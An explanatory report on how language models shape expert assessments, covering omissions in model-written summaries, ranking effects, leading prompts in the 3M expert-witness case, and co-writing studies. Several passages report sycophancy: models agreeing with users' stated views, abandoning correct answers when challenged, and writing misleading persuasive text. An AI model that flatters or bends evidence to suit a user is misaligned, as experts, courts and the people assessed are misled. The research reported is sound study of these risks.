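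Other experts face a similar problem. A surveyor who asks a model what to inspect in a house from the 1930s will get a list that suits most houses of that age. If a previous owner dug out a cellar without permission, the surveyor needs to find it, but the list may not help.

### Do users end up with one-sided evidence?

The best experimental evidence comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), which asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how sure they were, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

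When the chatbot presented random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with only 5.9% when it followed its default behaviour. The default was no better than instructing the chatbot to confirm participants' guesses, in which case 8.4% found the rule. People who believed the rule was "add two" might see 8-10-12 and grow more confident, although the sequence fitted both their guess and the actual rule. When the chatbot presented sequences chosen to contradict the guess, only 14.1% found the rule, about half the rate for random ones.

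Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable each one is given the evidence so far, and the chatbot generates an example from that hypothesis. If she treats the example as independent evidence, her confidence in the hypothesis tends to rise. But averaged over everyone who might have picked different hypotheses, the probability of each hypothesis does not change, so people as a group have learned nothing. If the examples come from the true process instead, a rational person moves towards the truth.

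In an assessment, unlike in the game, the model doesn't produce the evidence. The girl's teacher fills in the rating scale, and the score can come back low. So a model that only suggests tests is less able to mislead than one that supplies the examples. The risk is greatest with tests that tend to come out high under both explanations, as the rating scale does. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025), a paper without new data, adds that users may mistake repeated information for new evidence. Three paragraphs from a model on why the girl's behaviour fits attention deficit contain no more evidence about her than the referral did.

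There is no direct evidence from practising assessors. A suitable study would give psychologists the same referral with and without a model's suggestions and record which explanations they considered, which tests they chose and what they asked, but nobody seems to have published one. Van Zyl's warning that early suggestions replace psychologists' own hypotheses rests largely on research from medicine.

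### What experts miss on their own

Unaided experts also gather incomplete evidence. Frangi, Schincariol and colleagues (2025), in *Under‐Interpretation of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment*, use the psychologist Itiel Dror's model of expert judgement, which separates bias in what experts observe from bias in what they conclude. They describe two consultants who assessed a defendant from the same clinical interview. One reported no relevant symptoms and the other reported paranoid and bizarre delusions, so their disagreement began with what they observed.

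Frangi and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that bias in forensic psychiatry and psychology arises mainly at this stage of observation. If so, reviewing the reasoning in a finished report would miss much of that bias, whether or not anyone used a language model.

Two of the criminal cases they discuss show how a missing test or question can affect a case. Herbert Weinstein strangled his wife in New York, and a neurologist for the defence linked the crime to a cyst seen on a brain scan. Nobody tested whether Weinstein could control his impulses or whether he was psychotic. In Italy, the lawyer for the serial killer Gianfranco Stevanin argued that an old brain injury had left Stevanin unable to stop during violent sex, and the first court found him insane. On appeal, the prosecutor showed that Stevanin had done the same things with his girlfriend and had always stopped in time, and the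 court found him sane.

Experts may also record symptoms more carefully when they need them to support their conclusion. According to *Are symptoms assessed differently for schizophrenia and other psychoses*, a study of insanity reports, experts who judged a defendant insane described symptoms more thoroughly if the defendant had a psychotic disorder other than schizophrenia. In schizophrenia cases, whether the report recorded delusions made no difference to the conclusion, and experts seem to have relied on the diagnosis itself.

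However, few psychiatrists in one experiment looked mainly for evidence that supported their first diagnosis. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes how researchers steered the psychiatrists towards a wrong first diagnosis of depression in a patient with Alzheimer's disease, then let them choose from 12 further pieces of information, six for each diagnosis.

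| Search | Share of psychiatrists | Reached the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for depression | 13% | 30% |
| Balanced | 44% | 53% |
| Mostly against depression | 43% | 73% |

The psychiatrists in this experiment chose from a list that covered both diagnoses equally, but a model's list of suggested tests may cover only one diagnosis.

A model may also suggest tests or questions that the expert would not have thought of. If the psychologist in the invented example would never have considered trauma, and the model suggests the interview, she makes 84 fewer errors among the 780 high scorers. This is the same difference as before, but here the improvement comes from the model's suggestion. Such a reminder may most help an expert who rarely sees a condition or who is tired at the end of the day.

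Research on family doctors supports this. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial with simulated patients, reported in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* describes two studies, in the UK and Greece, in which doctors diagnosed more accurately and managed patients better when they received a list of possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation than when they worked unaided. The lists did not come from a language model. In related work, doctors who didn't mention the possibility of cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end.

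*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda's older rule-based software helped staff follow guidelines for specific conditions but was too narrow to close gaps in how they took patients' histories. Penda saw some improvements in care after it gave clinicians feedback from an early tool built on a language model.

The research on family doctors suggests that first hypotheses strongly affect an assessment, and that a list of possible explanations given early does too. A good list is therefore valuable, but an incomplete one is harmful, especially if the expert would have thought of the missing explanation without it. Whether models help assessors on balance depends on how often they bring up an explanation the assessor would have missed and how often they lead the assessor to overlook one, and neither rate is known.

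Psychologists who always start from a model's list of hypotheses could also become less able over time to notice what it lacks. Van Zyl cites a study of doctors who regularly used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, their detection rate was 22%, down from 28% before they had the AI. The ability to form hypotheses might fade with disuse in the same way, but spotting growths on a screen is a very different skill, and nobody has shown this decline in psychologists.

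## What is lost when a model reads the file for the expert?

A psychologist who gives the right tests and asks the right questions can still miss evidence that is already in her file. If a language model condenses the 400-page file in the memory case to four pages, most of what it leaves out should go, including the duplicate copies of a discharge letter. But it can also leave out a relevant fact, such as the school report on the man's poor memory as a child.

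Which facts are relevant depends on the question. A court asking about causation can't ignore that school report, though a family doctor probably could. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego on 147 summaries that the original GPT-4 (March 2023) had written of patients' notes. The physicians complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinations five times. One summary left out a source note's statement that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant.

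The San Diego tool used the same prompt for everyone, although emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a file. Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions. A psychologist who asks only for "a summary of these records" risks similar omissions, because she hasn't told the model what the court wants to know.

### Why an omission is harder to find than a hallucination

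The psychologist can catch a false statement in the summary more easily than an omission. If the summary dates a brain scan to April, she can open the scan report and see that it was May. But if it leaves out a finding from the school report, the remaining text still reads smoothly, and nothing in it would lead her back to that report.

The two checks also take very different amounts of time. Suppose the four-page summary contains 100 statements, and she needs three minutes to trace each one to its source. After five hours she has found every statement the file doesn't support, but at most the omitted facts that happened to be near something she looked up. To find all the omissions, she has to read the whole file, the 13-hour job that the summary was supposed to save her. Source-linked output, in which each statement points to the page that supports it, shortens the five hours but doesn't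 help her find omissions, because a missing statement has no link.

Hudon calls omission arguably the most dangerous error in forensic work, because a report can still look coherent and balanced when a contrary fact is missing. His examples of such facts include past malingering (faking symptoms), intoxication, and a witness who contradicts the person being assessed. Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than hallucinations. Neither paper tested this experimentally, but the difference in checking time makes it very plausible.

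Researchers who ask users to report a model's errors face the same problem, because they learn only about the omissions users noticed. Such studies probably undercount omissions more than hallucinations.

### Error rates in summaries

Early summaries often contained errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, and only 33% had no errors. Potential for harm was low for most of the errors, averaging 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7.

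That study had no human comparison, but *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) did. A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. The researchers took 100 stays of three to six days at a San Francisco hospital and had GPT-4 Turbo write a summary of each from the notes. Hospital physicians looked for errors in the model's summaries and in those the patients' own doctors had written, without knowing which was which. Two physicians checked each pair against the complete notes, so they had a fair chance of spotting omissions.

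| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

GPT-4 Turbo left out twice as many relevant facts as the physicians did. It hallucinated less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor who treated the patient may know things that nobody wrote down. Reviewers gave 11 errors a score of 4 or more, meaning a potential for permanent harm. The model made six of these errors and the physicians made five, and ten of the 11 were omissions.

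Despite this, the reviewers rated the model's and the physicians' summaries about equally for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5). They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. An expert who judges a summary by how well it reads may therefore prefer the one that leaves out more.

A newer model produced far fewer hallucinations, but omissions remained common. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in 2025, in which a tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 physicians a draft summary for each of their patients every morning. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported hallucinations in 2, inaccuracies in 20 and omissions in 25. They judged that 88 of the 100 could do no harm even unedited.

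One draft was rated as likely to cause moderate harm. It included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already completed the nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent a different problem. Even if every statement in the draft were true, a reader would misunderstand the treatment. Two independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

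The tool's design may partly explain why it produced so few hallucinations and so many omissions. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, it writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the other notes in date order, adds what seems important, and tags each addition with its source. Finally, it checks the summary for claims that the notes don't support. This can remove false statements, but the tool has no similar check for facts in the notes that the summary lacks.

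Some of the omissions would matter much more in an expert's report. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports the pilot's finding that drafts often failed to convey uncertainty about the diagnosis or left out competing diagnoses. A doctor continuing an agreed treatment may not need this information, but a court does because it has to know which other explanations the expert considered.

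According to the paper, physicians could identify the omissions when they reviewed the drafts. But the pilot could only count omissions that physicians had identified, and most of the feedback concerned drafts they had chosen to use, which were probably better than the rest. So the true omission rate may well be higher than 25%. The physicians had also treated these patients, whereas the psychologist in the memory case knows the man's past mainly from his file.

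In one study, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% had omissions. In another, the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2% and 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably does make fewer of both errors, but the studies used different kinds of hospital record and different reviewers, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The Stanford pilot also had no physician-written summaries for comparison.

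In the Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written each one. They found the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. They trusted the physicians' version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

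Newer models may omit less, partly because they write more. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a larger and newer model made fewer errors than an earlier one and wrote longer notes. The longer notes left out less but contained somewhat more false statements. They also take longer to review, so an expert who asks for a fuller summary saves less time.

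### Transcripts and interview notes

Much of the evidence in an assessment comes from conversation. *For the record*, a review of transcription tools in health care, explains that a transcript has to be faithful to what people said, while writing notes from a conversation requires judgement about what to keep.

One wrong letter in a transcript can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a mother tells a social worker "I'm not coping" and the transcription tool writes "I'm now coping", the notes may describe a family that needs no help. The social worker can catch this by listening to the recording, if it still exists. Otherwise she has to rely on her memory, and she may have taken no notes because the tool was recording.

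The best error counts for notes come from medicine. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the note. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians in California used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. They reported omissions in 64 notes (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). In 33 notes (9.3%), the tool had wrongly included or misattributed something that people really said. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The same mistake could happen when the psychologist interviews the claimant together with his partner.

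In 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%), physicians found an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. Hallucinations were this serious more often than omissions (9 of 41 compared with 7 of 64), which suggests that omissions aren't always the greater danger. But physicians could rate only the omissions they remembered. They typically reviewed a note about four hours after the appointment, and nobody compared the notes with the recordings. A psychologist who writes her report three weeks after an interview will remember less. The study also didn't measure how often physicians make the same errors in notes they write themselves.

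Hallucination rates can vary widely depending on what researchers count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. That rate is per sentence, so it isn't directly comparable to the 42% for GPT-4's emergency summaries. If hallucinations occur independently, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. The cited study also found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate.

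A note can also mislead by emphasising the wrong things. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, one doctor said the tool sometimes "emphasised the more minor problems" when a conversation had covered several. The tool also leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. If it does this in an assessment interview, the notes may fit a common explanation better than the interview did.

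### Social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interview study is the main source on transcription tools in British social work. It covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute found time savings and other benefits, but also risks of bias, hallucinations and unpredictable output that could seriously misrepresent people.

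*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers disagreed widely about how accurate the tools are and who should oversee them. They may have used different tools in different conditions. A home visit with a television on, for example, is harder to transcribe than a meeting in an office. Some may also have checked their notes more carefully than others. Interviews can't establish an error rate, which would require comparing a sample of finished notes with the recordings.

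Even a perfect transcript leaves out what nobody said aloud. A social worker on a home visit may notice an empty fridge, or a child who goes quiet when his stepfather comes in. Unless she adds these observations herself, a draft written from the transcript will omit them, and its accurate quotations may make it look complete.

Some omissions follow a pattern across many files. The London School of Economics reports on research into model-written summaries of care notes. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared more often in descriptions of men, and similar needs among women were more likely to be left out or to sound less serious. A social worker who reads one woman's summary has no reason to suspect this, because the pattern shows only when someone compares many summaries of men and women with similar needs. If a council decides on support from such summaries, some women may get less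 than they need.

### Chronologies

A chronology lists events in date order, usually with a source for each. Compiling one is more than clerical work, because the compiler has to decide what happened when.

In the memory case, suppose the accident happened in March and the family doctor wrote in a June letter that the man "has been forgetful since before Christmas". If the model files this under June, the forgetfulness will appear to have begun three months after the accident, whereas filing it under December places it before the accident. Either entry would cite the same genuine letter, so the psychologist will notice a wrong date only if she reads the letter itself.

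Contradictions can disappear in the same way. The man's partner says the trouble began in April, and his employer says it began the previous autumn. A list with one line per event has room for only one date, so a reader who sees April will not know that the witnesses disagree. An empty year in the list is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the man was well, that his records are lost, or that the model skipped them.

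There is little evidence on how often models make these errors in expert work. Hudon's overview describes a 2025 case study in which GPT-4o organised and summarised material from forensic psychiatric reports, but gives no hallucination or omission rates for it.

### Ranking and culling

When there are too many documents to read, software can score each one for how well it fits a question and rank them from highest to lowest. It can also cull the set by removing every document below a certain score. An expert who works from a ranked list can still open the last document if she has time, but she never sees the ones that the software culled. An expert's use of a model for culling was disputed in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell.

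Rank affects how much attention people pay to an item, even when the order is meaningless. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners, which did not involve a language model. Examiners often use a database that compares an unknown print with millions of known ones and lists the most similar first. The experimenters shuffled the results of such searches before passing them on. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

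Stewart and Kukucka found a weaker effect in their own experiment. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three candidate matches, to which they randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber (4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20). But when they chose a culprit, they picked each candidate about equally often. The participants were also inattentive, and only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen.

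A model's ranking of documents probably influences experts in a similar way, though the experiments with prints and faces don't prove it. The effect could be stronger with documents, because a fingerprint examiner can look at every candidate on a short list, while a psychologist may never reach document 3,000. But a model's ranking isn't random, and if the top documents are usually the most relevant, she is right to spend more time on them. The harm comes when she takes an important document's low rank as a sign that it doesn't matter.

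The wording of the search matters too. A search for "memory problems after the accident" will tend to favour documents written after the accident. The school report may never use the word "memory", in which case a keyword search for that word would miss it. A language model can connect "could not follow simple instructions" with memory, so it has a better chance of finding the report if the psychologist asks about the man's childhood.

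### Files too long for the model, or for the expert

A model can also miss a document because the document never reached it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a limit on how many it can handle at once. The tool in San Diego could handle 8,192 tokens, including its own answer. At roughly 600 tokens a page, that is less than 14 pages. The physicians complained about this limit 27 times, and one found that a summary covered only two notes.

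Kahl and colleagues give limits of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout. By the same rough estimate, the 400 pages of the memory case come to 240,000 tokens and would fit in either model. A file of 10,000 pages comes to 6 million, far too long for GPT-5.1. Software can get around the limit by splitting the file or by passing on only the passages that seem relevant, but the expert may not know which pages the model never received. Kahl and colleagues warn that a higher limit doesn't guarantee a better summary, because more text can also confuse a model.

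The error rates above are weak evidence about files this long. The San Francisco study excluded hospital stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes (roughly 50 pages). The Stanford tool summarised the notes of a single hospital stay. A legal file may mix scanned letters, handwriting and witness statements from several decades, and there seem to be no published omission rates for current models on such files.

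An expert can't read all of a 10,000-page file. At two minutes a page, it would take her 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Suppose she has time for 1,000 pages, and 100 of the 10,000 matter. If she uses her experience to choose what to read, she might find 50 of them. If a search tool puts 80 of those 100 among its top 1,000 pages, she finds 30 more by following its ranking. These numbers are invented, but with a file this size, the tool doesn't have to be very good to improve on her own selection.

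She would still miss 20 pages, and it would be hard for her to find out. If she checked 300 of the 9,000 remaining pages at random, she would have about an even chance of seeing none of the 20, so finding none would be weak evidence that the tool had missed nothing. She would do better to check where the tool is likely to fail, such as handwritten nursing notes that the scanner couldn't read.

In the Stanford pilot, a model found something an expert might have missed. April Liang, a hospital physician and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients she met shortly before they went home. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but which the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. Physicians' average exhaustion score also fell during the pilot, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a less tired expert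 may overlook less. Physicians estimated that the drafts saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the computer logs showed three at most.

Kahl and colleagues recommend using a model's summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the notes. The psychologist has to leave most of a 10,000-page file unread, so she loses little by letting a search tool help her choose what to read. But she could read a 400-page file in two days, and if she relies on a summary instead, she may miss the school report.

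## How can prompts and drafts pull an opinion to one side?

A language model summarizing records for a psychologist may leave out a school report because it misjudged what mattered, or because she asked for a report that blames an accident. Readers of the finished report can't tell which without her prompt, which they rarely see. In a 2026 Texas lawsuit, however, the other side's lawyers obtained about 350 pages of an expert's conversations with ChatGPT.

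### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

In January 2020, a flammable gas leaked from a worn hose at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston and exploded, killing three people. Mondaq's *Expert Reports Generated By Artificial Intelligence Are Prone To Being Ignored* describes one of the resulting lawsuits, Laake v. 3M Company. Federal investigators had found that the factory's gas detection and alarm system wasn't working, and the plaintiffs claimed that 3M hadn't serviced it properly.

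3M's lawyers hired Autenrieth, an engineer at KnightHawk Engineering, to say whether the company's technicians had met the standard of care. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that they hired him just weeks before the trial and that he had never testified as an expert in court. His 30-page report cost $90,000, at $475 an hour, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

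An expert witness told ChatGPT in his first prompt that 3M had retained him for its defence and that he needed to show the company had met the standard of care, according to Blaze Media's *'Expert witness' humiliated in $61 million lawsuit* (2026). He also asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at watson grinding". Koebler published the prompts in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (2026).

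*AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026), an opinion piece by an Australian computer scientist, reports that ChatGPT returned a draft 17 minutes after that request. According to the draft's opening, the engineer had been asked to evaluate whether 3M met the standard of care. On the same page, the draft left it to the court to allocate legal fault and then gave 3M "0% technical causative responsibility".

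The final report omitted the draft's statement that 3M was 0% responsible. When ChatGPT reviewed the text, it described that sentence as an "easy target" for a lawyer, Mondaq reports. The review therefore helped remove the most obvious sign that the draft, which the model had also helped produce, was one-sided.

In other prompts, the engineer asked how particular machines worked and how to undermine a witness for the other side. In one, the engineer uploaded images of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" This looks bad for an expert on gas detectors, although an experienced engineer might ask the same question to identify an unfamiliar model.

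The day before the engineer's deposition (questioning under oath before trial), 3M's side handed over 14,000 pages of documents, including a five-page "Citation Overlay" that listed sources for the draft report. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that Will Moye, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, found the overlay by using Claude to scan the documents quickly. The parties paused the deposition for three hours while the engineer's side gathered the chat history. No court had ordered this. In another case, a federal magistrate judge has ordered an expert to disclose prompts, but that ruling is still under review.

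### How much did ChatGPT write, and did it matter?

The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the report, or 90% in another version of the claim. The engineer first testified that "AI did not write my report", then said that it had helped with "formatting and everything else". Mondaq reports that at trial he agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a figure of 85% to 90%. None of the accounts explains how anyone calculated these percentages. Counting matching words would not show who first thought of the arguments.

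3M told CBS News that the witness was independent and had reviewed the facts and reached his own conclusions before he used AI to help prepare the report. His lawyer, Janina Wojtkowski, said he had used it for formatting, structuring and drafting after reviewing thousands of pages. She denied that he had delegated his opinions to ChatGPT and called the public accounts a "selective distortion of the record". His employer also defended his independence and said the published excerpts lacked context.

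The engineer testified that using AI wasn't wrong "because I had an opinion already". He may already have had one, and the chat history can't disprove it. But an expert with an honest opinion still needs to find out what counts against it, and asking ChatGPT to show 0% fault is a poor way to do that. Having an early opinion also doesn't show that he checked each argument ChatGPT added.

3M dropped him from its witness list after the deposition, and the plaintiffs called him to testify about his prompts. In August 2026, the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs. 3M disputes the verdict and plans to appeal.

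One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Adam Lewis, believes that calling the engineer affected the outcome, but the verdict alone can't show this. In November 2025, before the engineer wrote his report, another jury put 3M's share of the fault at 49%, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers on EZ Newswire. *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a third jury found 3M not responsible at all. The trials had different plaintiffs and may have had different evidence. The chat history may have damaged the defence, but the 30% share in this trial is well within the range that the other juries reached without it.

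### When the expert only hints at the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view the user has expressed or implied. Maura Grossman, who studies the use of AI in law, told CBS News that the tools are sycophantic and that experts who rely on them will get slanted responses. In the 3M case, though, the engineer asked for a one-sided report. Even a model that isn't sycophantic might have written one, just as it would write one side of a school debate.

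Sycophancy matters more when an expert wants an honest answer but reveals which answer she expects. Research on sycophancy suggests that models respond to hints, although Swift argues that a chatbot can't take a hint, so the engineer had to put in writing what a human assistant would have understood. If the psychologist asks, "He seems to be exaggerating, doesn't he?", she probably makes a "yes" more likely.

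One cause is the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

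In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested three models on mathematics and medical questions. After each answer, they told the model that it was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. They gave up right answers most often when the objection included a citation, and an expert may well cite a source when objecting.

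Models also write persuasive text when they know enough to reject the request. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for text such as a note telling patients to switch from a branded drug to a supposedly safer alternative that was actually the same drug. Some models complied every time. They did much better when the researchers told them they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first.

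Those tests used models that developers have since replaced, though Batista and Griffiths' number game suggests that the newer GPT-5.1 is still sycophantic by default. No published study seems to measure how much a model's draft report changes when the prompt names the side that hired the expert.

Users often like models that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right, and rated its answers as better. An expert choosing the model that seems most perceptive may therefore end up with the one that agrees with her most.

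### The side that pays

Experts lean towards the side that hires them even when they don't use a language model. This is hard to prove from real trials, because lawyers can look for an expert who already holds views that favour their side. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues solved this problem by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and leading some to believe they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence.

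The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Without bias, the figure would be 50%.

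The bias was stronger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires the expert to judge traits such as a lack of remorse, than on an instrument based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. This suggests that allegiance affects experts most where a report requires interpretation. A model's phrasing can also make the most difference there.

The two biases can reinforce each other. Suppose a psychologist hired by the other driver's insurer thinks there is a 60% chance that the claimant's memory problems began before the accident. She gives a model this estimate and asks whether it is right. The reply is yes, with four reasons.

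If she treats the model as an independent colleague who is right 80% of the time, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8/0.2). Her odds rise from 1.5 to 6, which raises her probability from 60% to 86%. But if the model would agree with her in 95% of cases where she is right and 70% of cases where she is wrong, the ratio is only 1.36, and her probability should rise to about 67%. If it would agree with her whatever the truth, she has learned nothing from the agreement and should stay at 60%. The four reasons may still be useful if they point her to evidence she hadn't considered, but she has to judge that evidence herself.

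She began by leaning towards the insurer, so the extra confidence also favours the insurer. A psychologist working for the claimant could have the opposite conversation with the same model and become equally confident that the accident was to blame.

Human assistants can be sycophantic too, and a junior colleague usually knows which side is paying the expert. A model has only the information in the prompt and the documents, so an expert who first removes the letter of instruction could use one to get a reading of the file that isn't influenced by which side hired her.

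### One file, two prompts

In the memory case, one psychologist asks a model whether the March accident caused a lasting memory impairment, and asks for the evidence for and against each explanation. Another writes that the other driver's insurer has retained her and asks the model to show that the accident did not cause the man's problems. This table uses invented sentences to illustrate how the two drafts could differ.

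| Evidence in the file | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Low memory scores; questionnaire suggests depression | "The scores fit a brain injury, depression or a long-standing difficulty." | "Depression is a well-known cause of low memory scores." |
| Normal result on the test of effort | "Exaggeration is unlikely." | Not mentioned |
| Partner dates the problem to April, employer to the previous autumn | "The witnesses disagree about when it began." | "His employer noticed the problem months before the accident." |
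| Doctor's letter: forgetful "since before Christmas" | "The letter supports the earlier date." | "His own doctor confirms this." |
| School report of poor memory at age nine | "He may have had a weak memory before an injury made it worse." | "His school recorded memory difficulties when he was nine." |

The file supports every sentence in the right-hand column, so the second psychologist will find no errors if she traces each one to its source, as source-linked output would let her do. She will see the slant only if she notices that the draft leaves out the partner and the test of effort and doesn't address whether the accident made an existing problem worse.

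The second draft may reach the right conclusion, since three sources date the trouble to before the accident. 3M's defence may also be right, and one jury accepted it in full. But even when the conclusion is true, a draft written from a leading prompt is poor evidence for it, because the model would have written something similar if the conclusion were false.

### Drafts that nobody asked to slant

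A neutral prompt doesn't guarantee a neutral draft, because even the choice of verb can slant it. "The claimant denied drinking heavily" makes him sound evasive, while "the claimant said that he drinks little" does not. Clinicians routinely write "denied", so a model that learned from clinical notes may do the same, and a judge may take the word as a hint that the claimant was evasive.

The order of the evidence matters too. If the draft describes the crash and the low memory scores first and mentions the doctor's letter on page nine, the letter may look like a minor complication. If it opens with the letter, the crash looks less important. The model has to put the evidence in some order, and the psychologist may then think through the case in that order.

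A draft also states how sure the expert is, sometimes before she has decided. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. Suppose she would have put the chance that the accident caused the impairment at 45%, but the draft reads "the accident probably caused the impairment". If the anchoring effect raises her estimate by only ten percentage points, her answer to the court's question changes from no to yes.

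Rewriting takes work, which gives an expert another reason to keep the opinion in a draft. She can change "caused" to "may have caused" in a second, but if five pages build up to "caused", an honest revision means rewriting them all, which could take an evening. She will do that if she is sure the draft is wrong, but may leave it as it is if she only has doubts. The engineer in the 3M case testified that ChatGPT had helped him draft "a straw man to build off of", meaning a rough version to improve. According to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*, large parts of his report were identical to what ChatGPT had first produced.

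An expert can also slant a report by choosing among several neutral drafts. Swift predicts that people who worry about disclosure will ask for five framings and pick the one they like, which leaves no record of what they wanted. Suppose a surveyor asks a model five times what a house is worth, and the answers scatter randomly around £400,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000. If she always picks the highest, her figure will average about £411,600, even though none of her prompts was leading and the model did produce the figure she uses.

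### Does writing with a model change the writer's mind?

Experiments on co-writing suggest that a slanted draft affects what the writer believes as well as the wording, so even a careful expert may fail to correct it before signing.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant set up to suggest text for one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers in a later survey had shifted in the same direction.

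Social media is a topic on which many people have no firm view, and GPT-3 is now very old. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with 2,582 participants and topics including the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position of the assistant's suggestions. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

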